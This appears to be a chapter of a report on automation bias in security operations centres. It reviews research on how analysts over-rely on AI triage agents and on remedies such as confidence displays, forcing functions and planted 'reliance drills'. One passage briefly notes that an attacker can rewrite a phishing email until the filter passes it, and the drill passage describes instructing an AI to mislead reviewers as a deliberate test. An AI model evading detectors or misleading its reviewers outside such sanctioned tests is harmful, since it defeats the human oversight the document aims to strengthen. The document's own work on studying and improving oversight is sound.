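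Attackers can take advantage of delays in releasing security changes. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 began with an urgent change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular programming framework. A slower rollout would have left some of them exposed for longer. But a staged rollout need not take days. CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed computers so quickly that a short pause between stages would probably have revealed the problem.

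A staged release also catches only faults that appear during the stages. Microsoft saw no ill effects for more than three months after it began rolling out the software change involved in its email outage, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). A new detection rule that misses attacks may cause no visible trouble at any stage, so a company would have to plant test attacks at each stage and check that the rule detects them.

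Reversible actions limit the damage from faults that get through. In Cloudflare's February outage, many customers could restore their own service because the task had only withdrawn their addresses. About 300 address blocks had also lost their settings, which engineers did not finish restoring until 23:03, more than four hours after they had stopped the task. A response agent can quarantine an email instead of deleting it, or disconnect a computer instead of wiping it. Backups offer the same protection only if the agent cannot delete them.

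Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last working file if it cannot read a new one. If no old file is available, it lets traffic through without bot scores. That keeps websites running, but an attacker who could cause the failure could switch off the filter. Cloudflare also planned to automatically stop changes that are too fast or too broad, such as the withdrawal of a thousand address blocks within an hour. A SOC could similarly limit how many computers an agent may disconnect without a person's approval.

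Two checks are less likely to fail together if they use separate evidence. CrowdStrike's validator compared the rule with a faulty definition, while a trial on a real computer would not have depended on that definition. An AI reviewer shares fewer of the first agent's blind spots if it runs its own searches instead of reading only that agent's report. Using a different model may also help, although the same cases can still be hard for both models.

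An organisation can measure how often two of its checks miss the same attacks. It would collect attacks that the first check is known to have missed, mix them into ordinary cases, and count how many the second check catches. The second check might miss 20% of these attacks or 60%, and its overall accuracy would not show which.

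## How much to automate, and at which stage

All these problems depend partly on how people and software divide the work, so changing that division is an obvious first remedy. Researchers describe the division by the degree of automation, which is how much of a task software does. The degree rises when software does more within one of the four stages or also takes over a later stage.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, illustrates degrees of automation with a device that helps pilots avoid collisions. At the lowest degree, the device displays all nearby aircraft. At higher degrees, it could display only the most dangerous one, suggest climbing or turning left, or order a climb. A security tool could similarly list every event on a computer, pick out the suspicious ones, suggest responses, or disconnect the computer.

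This only ranks systems, and it can't compare every pair. For example, it doesn't place a tool that fully interprets the evidence above or below one that interprets little but also suggests a response. Some SOC researchers also use "degree of automation" differently. Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 review *Humans and Automation* uses it to mean the number of processes a SOC automates, and uses "level" to mean how much freedom the software has within each.

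### The lumberjack effect

More automation is expected to improve performance while the software works but leave people worse off when it fails. Wickens and others call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means no trend.

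| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload trend fell just short of statistical significance, and in two experiments people with more automation reported a much higher workload. Tau also measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so a SOC can't use a tau of −0.34 to estimate how many extra attacks its analysts would miss.

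The trade-off looked sharpest when software went from informing people to choosing for them. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team attributes this to people understanding a situation better when they have to choose the action themselves, which fits Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing. But the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a group that included Onnasch and Manzey.

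The team also doubted the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation, since they found no degree that brought benefits without some added risk. They instead recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a person's failure to take over from the automation would have serious consequences.

### A test in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of their control room. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of help from software. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall. Neither their workload nor their performance during failures changed as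 expected.

The meta-analysis team, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the software guiding the crews never failed. The failure was a valve in the plant that didn't close, and a working aid might well help people deal with that. They also said the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures. Its awareness test asked which readings were important, which a crew could answer without knowing what the readings were.

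Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their conclusion. They had argued earlier that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so data from one kind of work can't reliably predict performance in another.

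The point about the valve is persuasive because a SOC needs to know what happens when its triage agent is wrong, and the nuclear study didn't test that. But even if the study is rejected, very little evidence from experts doing realistic work supports the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance to such work is an open question. A SOC resembles a control room more than a student experiment, so its managers have reason to expect the trade-off but no good estimate of its size.

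### Telling people what is happening, or what to do

In a 2001 experiment, Sarter and Schroeder compared automation that informs pilots with automation that chooses a response for them. The experiment simulated icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. Each of the 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

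Pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with correct advice and 89% with wrong advice. At those rates, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused. Wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports, so Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays unless the aid was perfectly reliable. However, a later study did not replicate this result, and the original had only nine pilots in each group.

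Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military task, in which 18 people decided which unit should attack which target. Participants were right 89% of the time without help and 70% of the time when the aid was wrong. When the aid was right in 80% of cases, its mistakes did more harm if it recommended decisions than if it only organised information. When it was right in 60% of cases, mistakes by both kinds of aid did harm. People may defer to recommendations more once they have come to trust an aid somewhat, which would explain why the difference appeared only with the more reliable aid.

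Wickens describes an experiment in which people moved a simulated robotic arm by hand, by hand with an on-screen line showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The first six trials used correct information, but the seventh used wrong coordinates that led the arm into a table. The autopilot gave the best results on the first six trials and the worst on the seventh. The line without the autopilot helped on the first six trials and did little harm on the seventh.

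Here the aid itself failed, so the main objection to the nuclear study doesn't apply. But inattention may be a simpler explanation than lost understanding. When the autopilot fails, the arm hits the table unless the operator intervenes, whereas an operator steering by hand would have to steer it into the table. An inattentive person will therefore do worse with the autopilot, however well they understand the task.

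Information and instructions can be hard to separate in alert triage. A tool that reports "this computer contacted a server used by malware" leaves the analyst to decide what to do. A label of "safe" is also information, but it works as an instruction because the only sensible response is to close the alert. To get the benefit of a status display, a SOC would need its tool to show evidence that could support more than one conclusion.

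### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Wickens later gave a threshold of 75% for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts. The 70% figure is a rough average, since the icing results imply a higher threshold.

The type of error an aid makes also matters. In a 2006 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, but only the one that raised false alarms was clearly worse for students than no aid.

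The threshold is a poor guide for tools that search for rare attacks, since a tool that labels every alert harmless would easily pass it. Conversely, in the first section's invented SOC, fewer than 1% of the triage tool's warnings were right, but the tool made real attacks about 89 times as common in the analysts' queue as among the original alerts. Such a tool can be well worth having if people treat its warnings as places to look.

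### Three policies for security work

A security team can let software inform people who then decide, let it act unless a person vetoes the action, or let it handle a whole class of cases alone. The first two differ mainly when nobody is paying attention, since under the second the action goes ahead instead of waiting for someone to decide.

Having software inform people and leave the decision to them suits decisions that are rare, hard to reverse, or dependent on facts the software doesn't have. For example, an analyst deciding whether to shut down a hospital's records system needs to know what the wards are doing at that moment. This approach requires enough people with enough time to investigate, since an overloaded team may approve whatever the software recommends.

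A veto suits urgent actions that staff can undo. The veto period has to be long enough for someone to look at the evidence, and the SOC needs enough analysts to do so. If an agent proposes 40 actions an hour and each takes ten minutes to investigate, the SOC needs about seven analysts doing nothing else. With fewer, some actions will take effect without human review, even though the policy allows for a veto.

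Leaving the last step to people may help them stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots kept control of firing. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. This shows an effect on attention, but it doesn't necessarily mean that pilots would make better decisions about whether to fire.

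Whether to wait for a person depends on the cost of a wrong action and the cost of delay. Suppose an agent wants to disconnect a computer. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *W* the harm from disconnecting the computer by mistake, *D* the harm from waiting if the attack is real, and *c* the share of mistaken disconnections that a reviewer would prevent. Acting at once is better if *pD* is greater than *c*(1 − *p*)*W*, which means that *p* must exceed

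*cW* / (*cW* + *D*).

In the invented example below, waiting 20 minutes during a real attack leads to 100 hours of repair work. Disconnecting a laptop by mistake makes its user lose half an hour, while disconnecting a payment server by mistake creates 500 hours of work.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once if *p* is above, with a reviewer who prevents every mistake | 0.5% | 83% |
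| Act at once if *p* is above, with a reviewer who prevents 46% of mistakes | 0.2% | 70% |

The 46% is the share of wrong "malicious" verdicts that analysts rejected in Bono's trial. Waiting for review is less useful when the reviewer rejects fewer wrong verdicts. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and the real attacks a reviewer would dismiss, and both strengthen the case for acting immediately.

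The same agent with the same evidence could reasonably disconnect laptops by itself but ask a person before disconnecting servers. Whether to keep people "in the loop" can depend on the kind of machine and action, but many people argue about it as if a SOC's work were a single decision.

Software can best handle a class of cases alone when the cases are common, people have measured its accuracy on them, and mistakes do little harm or can be reversed. It should also be hard for an attacker to make malicious activity look like it belongs to the class. For example, a SOC might automatically close alerts caused by the company's own vulnerability scanner. If the software recognises the scanner by its IP address, it will also close alerts caused by an intruder who takes over that address. Checking for a signed record of each scheduled scan would be safer.

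The main drawback of this policy, as with alert filters, is that people stop seeing cases in the class and won't notice when they change. The company therefore has to keep testing the software with random samples or planted attacks.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Two American air-defence systems show how these policies differ on paper and in practice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both systems can identify aircraft and missiles, then either notify people, who decide whether to fire, or fire automatically unless someone stops them.

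The Army made automatic firing the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. Army training emphasised drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person confirmed the wrong target while the system was in the mode that left firing to people.

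The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several trained sailors helped identify aircraft, and manuals warned that the equipment might be wrong. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which used AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

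These cases can't show which policy is safer, because the systems faced different threats in different wars and there is no count of how often each policy prevented a mistake. They do show that the formal right to decide has limited value if training and time pressure push people towards one answer. A SOC manager who wants analysts to overrule an agent would have to allow time for that and accept some slower responses. If the team is judged only on alerts closed per hour, analysts will have a reason to agree with whatever the agent recommends.

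### What security researchers recommend, and what analysts want

*Humans and Automation* recommends more automation for well-defined processes and for less severe threats that the software models well, with analysts keeping the ambiguous work. The review also concludes that an organisation gains little from a SOC that is entirely human or entirely automated.

Sending ambiguous and severe alerts to people is a sensible starting point, but "ambiguous" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's own confidence. If an agent sends people only the cases it scores as uncertain, they won't see an attack that it confidently classifies as harmless. Sorting by severity can also miss attacks, since a serious intrusion may begin with an alert that looks minor.

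Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, advise SOCs that want to adopt automation without encouraging bias to choose what to automate task by task and process by process, appraise how well the automation performs, and train analysts to use it. Appraisal is probably the most important step, because the case for any of the three policies depends on how often the software is wrong. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* also recommends that SOCs tell analysts how reliable each tool has been over time. Neither paper bases its advice on an experiment comparing SOCs that followed it with SOCs that didn't.

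Analysts may dislike sharing a task with software. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred work that was either entirely human or fully automated, and showed little desire for anything in between. Tilbury and Flowerday see this as an obstacle to adopting automation and recommend introducing it gradually.

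The preference may be reasonable, because checking someone else's work can be tedious and an analyst who approves an agent's mistake may get the blame. A SOC could partly accommodate these analysts by dividing work by case, with software handling some alerts from start to finish and people handling others. The SOC would still mix people and software, but few individual tasks would. However, the survey measured what analysts want, and they may not know which arrangement catches the most attacks.

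The boundary will also move as software improves. In his 2017 essay *Security Orchestration and Incident Response*, Schneier wrote that "you can only automate what you're certain about." He thought antivirus software, firewalls and software updates met that condition, but responding to attacks did not, and he expected it to need people for a long time. By 2026, agents were investigating alerts and proposing responses, which was much of the work he had thought people would have to do. The CrowdStrike outage had also shown that the areas he considered certain were less so. A better test than certainty is whether an organisation knows how often the software makes mistakes and can limit the damage.

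### Who should look first

In code review and other open-ended searches, nobody has a complete list of the problems to find, which raises a further choice about how to divide the search between a person and an AI. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, describes four ways to do this. A person can review a list the AI has made, work separately from the AI and merge the results, use the AI only for tasks like formatting, or make a list first and ask the AI what is missing.

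Siddique argues that reviewing the AI's list is the riskiest of these. The list suggests what kinds of problem to look for, and checking its entries takes time away from looking for others. Reviewers may also doubt a problem they found if the AI did not mention it, and managers may shorten the schedule because the first draft took minutes. Siddique's model assumes that reviewers spend 60–70% of their effort verifying the AI's findings, but this figure has not been measured.

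Working separately avoids the first three problems but costs more. Suppose an AI finds 80% of the flaws in a program and a person finds 50%. If they work independently and tend to find different things, together they find 90%. If reading the AI's list first means the person finds only 20% of the remaining flaws, the total is 84%. Whether the extra six percentage points justify a full human review depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do, and the gain shrinks as the AI improves. With an AI that finds 98%, the same assumptions give totals of 99% and 98.4%.

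### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses the broader question of how well people work with AI, using a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This second difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

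The average covers cases with different results. When people were better than the AI, combining them tended to improve on both, possibly because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make results worse. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as text.

These experiments mostly used AI far weaker than the systems of late 2026. If the pattern still holds, adding a human reviewer will now reduce accuracy in more tasks, because the AI will more often be more accurate than the reviewer. Later evidence is consistent with this. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, a language model alone scored well above physicians who could consult one. Based on the estimates and points system from Bono's phishing trial, an agent with 80% precision and recall also scores better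 alone than under any of the arrangements with human review.

But nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis had people and AI work on the same decision. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better. Experiments also usually give people and AI the same information, so they provide little evidence about reviewers who can get information the AI lacks.

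### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

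The duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and running critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Most SOC tools will probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Airport screening equipment comes under separate aviation-security law, whose future rules must take the Act's requirements into account.

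Awareness alone is also a weak safeguard. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, yet followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked together, made about as many errors as individuals.

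## Helping people catch the aid's mistakes

However an organisation divides the work, people will still have to check some of the software's verdicts. Several remedies try to improve that check by changing what reviewers are held accountable for, what they have seen the aid do, what the screen shows them, or how much effort it takes to disagree. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on students or pilots, but very few on security staff.

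### Answering for accuracy

If people defer partly because they treat the aid as sharing the responsibility, making them answer for their decisions should lead them to check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with 181 participants. People made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or for overall performance, but accountability for speed did not help.

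Professionals may respond differently from students to being held accountable. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who themselves felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that is only a correlation, since a careful pilot may both feel accountable and check more. Pilots may also feel accountable before the experiment starts, which would leave less room for improvement than among students.

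A SOC manager can hold analysts to account only for the misses that someone discovers, and few are discovered. The manager could instead pick 2% of closed alerts at random and ask for the evidence behind each decision. An analyst who closes 100 alerts a day would then have to explain about two, without knowing in advance which. The manager should also count needless escalations, because an analyst who fears only misses can avoid them by escalating everything.

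### A second person, and a reminder to verify

Adding a second person may not help catch more mistakes, because each person might leave the checking to the other. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In Skitka's own experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors as individuals did.

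The second student was a weak check because both students watched the same screen and saw the same messages from the aid. The second student also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. A parallel NASA study, which Mosier and colleagues published in 2001, also found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots, but it had no comparison group of pilots working alone. Neither study tested a second reviewer who works separately, has no other tasks and doesn't see the first answer, though such a reviewer might do much better.

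Skitka used the same experiment to compare three ways of briefing people.

| What the researchers told the students | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must verify, and people tend to make omission and commission errors, which they could avoid in certain ways | 2.59 |

The order to verify made no reliable difference by itself. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages, perhaps because a label on every message doesn't show which ones are wrong. Explaining the two errors to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

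None of the briefings reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, even though the fullest briefing told them to keep watching when the aid was silent. The flying task began soon after the briefing, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit would last for weeks. A short talk about automation bias is worth giving because it takes little effort, but it probably won't help analysts notice what their tools have missed.

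### Training in which the aid fails

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it can fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by opening readings of tank levels and gas flows.

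The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. The aid worked perfectly in training for about half of them. For the rest, it failed to announce two of the ten training faults, and the researchers made sure these students found out. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

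| | Warned only | Warned and saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the aid's second miss | 22% | 18% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a problem. By the second miss, the other group had nearly caught up, presumably because the first miss had taught them the same lesson. In a real plant, they would have learned it through an accident. Analysts in a SOC might never learn it on the job, which strengthens the case for staging a miss in training.

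Seeing misses did not protect students from wrong advice. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74% of students started the wrong repair, with about the same share in each group. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse pattern. Students who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. A security team would therefore have to show analysts both a real attack that the tool never flagged and a confident verdict that was wrong.

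Most of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to disprove it. On earlier faults, students who rejected it had checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading that could have proved it wrong. These students needed to interpret the readings better, or to trust their own interpretation over the aid's, rather than to check more.

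The percentages come from about ten people in each group, and the test took place on the same day as the training, so the size and duration of the benefit are uncertain. The effect is plausible because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures influenced people more than its successes did. The effect also fits the 1993 finding that people kept watching an aid whose reliability varied.

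### Showing how confident the aid is

An analyst who knows that a tool is right 95% of the time still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong. A confidence value for each verdict could show which ones to check first. Suppose a tool marks 1,000 alerts as safe, 900 of them with 99% confidence and 100 with 80%. If those values are accurate, nine attacks are in the first group and 20 in the second. An analyst with time to open 100 alerts would come across 20 attacks by choosing the 80% group, and about three by choosing at random.

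McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots an aid's current confidence helps them use it. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its continually updated confidence. Those who saw it stalled significantly less often and judged the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which suggests that seeing the aid's confidence made them readier to doubt the aid after they had acted on it.

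The instructors could feel within seconds whether the aircraft was recovering. A SOC analyst gets no such signal, so has to rely more on the confidence value, which helps only if it is accurate. An attacker who has rewritten a phishing email until the filter passes it may also have raised the filter's confidence that the email is safe. Displaying that confidence would then make the analyst less likely to check it.

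An accurate value can mislead as well if people don't relate it to the harm at stake. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, work out when an analyst should escalate an alert. As with disconnecting a computer, the threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. With *M* for a missed attack and *F* for a false alarm, escalation is better when the chance of an attack is above

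*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being malicious. An analyst who sees "30% likely to be malicious" might reasonably read that as "probably fine" and close an alert that should be escalated. Showing the recommended action beside the number would prevent this mistake.

Chowdhury and Tanvir also report that badly designed confidence displays led to more missed attacks, but they simulated the analysts with fixed rules. Simulated analysts who saw no confidence values escalated anything the software scored at 50% or more, while those who saw the raw values escalated only at 70% or more. Applying a higher threshold to the same scores can only add misses, so the result follows from the assumption. It is still unknown whether real analysts would become that cautious about escalating.

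### Explanations that are quick to check

An explanation might help people see that a verdict is based on a mistake, or it might make the verdict more convincing. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reviews evidence for both. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it.

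This agrees with the view that people defer to save effort. An explanation that takes as long to check as the original problem gives people no new reason to check, and they may take its existence as a sign of quality. An analyst can test "The link leads to a login page on a domain registered yesterday" in a few seconds, but would have to read the earlier messages to test "The tone is consistent with earlier messages from this supplier." The screenshots that won over analysts in the university SOC were also quick to check.

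Explanations of "safe" verdicts are harder for people to check, because these verdicts usually depend on not finding something. To be useful, an explanation would have to list which records the software searched, over what period, and what it failed to obtain. An analyst could then notice, for example, that the software had never looked at the mail server's logs. No experiment appears to have tested such explanations in a SOC, although they address the error that mattered most in Bono's trial.

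Designers can also break an answer into parts. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were better at verifying and correcting an AI's data analysis when the AI set out its assumptions and intermediate goals in a form they could edit. In another study, people who saw part of the AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and those who saw the whole solution accepted even fewer.

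### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts someone's first response and makes them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. With an AI, the simplest version is to hide its answer until the person has recorded their own. The person has to look at the evidence to reach an answer, and any disagreement with the AI alerts them that one of the answers is wrong.

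The best-known test is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced automation bias less reliably than withholding the AI's answer or making people commit to their own first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. If a security team adopts such a design, its analysts may type a careless first answer just to see the AI's.

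The method failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, where three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They did worst with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If the first judgement is hard and uncertain, people may have little confidence in it and abandon it when the AI disagrees. Most of the favourable evidence comes from single decisions, but an analyst who investigates an incident by chatting with an agent makes many small judgements and may never have a clear point at which to decide before seeing the agent's answer.

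Bono's phishing trial allows a rough estimate of how much deciding before seeing the agent's verdict might help in email review. The control group caught 83% of the threats that the agent wrongly marked safe, while analysts who saw its verdicts from the start caught 54%. If people who decided first also caught 83%, and could change their answers after seeing the verdict, they would still do better than 54% as long as they kept more than about 65% of their correct answers (0.65 × 83% ≈ 54%).

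In that trial, seeing the verdicts saved little time per email, so deciding before seeing them need not take much longer than an ordinary review. But a person must still read every email, which loses the large amount of time saved by skipping those marked safe. Deciding first would therefore suit a small class of high-risk cases, such as requests to change a supplier's bank details, better than the whole queue. It also gives people some practice at working unaided, and recording their first answers shows how well they do it.

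### When disagreeing takes effort

Accepting an AI's suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean writing a report or finding the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this difference on 2,784 people recruited online. Each person checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. To reject a figure, half the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the others also had to type in the correct one.

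People who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, because the extra effort made them more reluctant to disagree. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but after statistical adjustment it was about the same in both groups.

In security, that exchange is usually a bad one, because a missed attack tends to do more harm than a false alarm. The person who decides also has different incentives from the organisation. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and overruling it means 15 minutes of paperwork. Overruling it benefits the organisation if a missed attack would do more harm than losing 150 minutes of work, as almost any would. But the analyst is certain to lose 15 minutes by overruling the verdict, and will probably never hear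 about an attack missed by accepting it.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge whether the AI is right and a different group make the corrections. A SOC could let analysts send a doubtful verdict to a colleague's queue with one click. It could also make accepting a verdict take as much effort as rejecting it, for example by asking for a line of evidence either way. This would slow down every case, including the great majority in which the software is right.

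Three other results from the experiment bear on the remedies above:

- A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. It was a small sum, and nobody had to justify their answers, so this is weak evidence against accountability.
- It made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Participants apparently got no feedback on them. The students in the spacecraft simulation did get feedback, which may be why failures changed their behaviour.
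- People caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Greater care does little for a reviewer who wouldn't recognise the mistake.

Participants who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier also missed fewer errors. Making people more sceptical might not have the same effect, and the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. But a team that chooses its most enthusiastic AI users to check the AI's work may be choosing people who miss more errors.

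### Planting mistakes on purpose

Airports test screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, and many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for people who use an AI's advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into the advice, by editing it or instructing the AI to mislead, and checks whether the user rejects the advice. In a SOC, a manager could replay an old intrusion with the AI's verdict changed from "malicious" to "safe".

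Planted mistakes may improve people's checking in two ways. The organisation knows the right answer to each one, so it can give the reviewer immediate feedback, which security work seldom provides. Planted mistakes also make targets less rare. If one case in 10,000 is a real threat, adding 100 planted threats to every 10,000 cases raises the share to about 1% for 1% more work. That is probably not enough to remove the effect of rarity, since Wolfe's volunteers still missed many targets at that rate. Planting enough threats to make up half of all cases would double the workload.

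Hunter and colleagues propose a procedure for drills that give users false advice, but they report no experiment. The organisation first chooses a mistake that is neither obvious nor trivial and assesses what could go wrong. After the drill, it checks that nobody acted on the false advice in a way that caused harm, tells the user what happened, and offers a warning or training if needed. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would never run a drill on a live system. A SOC should likewise avoid changing the verdict on an attack still under way.

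Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can also make staff anxious about being tricked, lead them to reject good advice, or push them towards AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. The last would be a serious problem for a SOC because analysts might paste confidential logs into a public chatbot.

A failed drill is not enough to show over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice when the person would have solved the problem better alone, so the organisation also needs to know how people do on the same case without the advice. In Bono's trial, more than a third of the misses that followed a wrong "safe" verdict would probably have happened without the verdict.

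### What 35 catches out of 50 can show

Suppose a manager plants 50 wrong "safe" verdicts over three months, and the analysts catch 35, or 70%. Even if the planted mistakes are a fair sample of the tool's real ones, 50 is few enough that the analysts' true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Narrowing this range to five percentage points either way would take roughly 320 planted mistakes.

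The manager should therefore be slow to infer a trend. If the team catches 40 of 50 planted mistakes in the next three months, the gain of ten percentage points could be luck. Results for individuals are even less reliable. If ten analysts each get five planted mistakes and each catches 70% on average, each has about a one in six chance of catching two or fewer. One or two of the ten would typically appear to be doing badly, even though all are equally good.

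The result also says little unless the manager counts how often analysts reject correct verdicts. Someone who rejects everything would catch all 50.

With a fair sample, the manager can estimate how many real mistakes got through. If the analysts also caught 14 real mistakes in those three months, and these were 70% of the total, there were about 20, and six went unnoticed. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number missed could be anywhere from three to 11. This estimate may be the best reason to plant mistakes, since an organisation can seldom work out how many it has missed in any other way.

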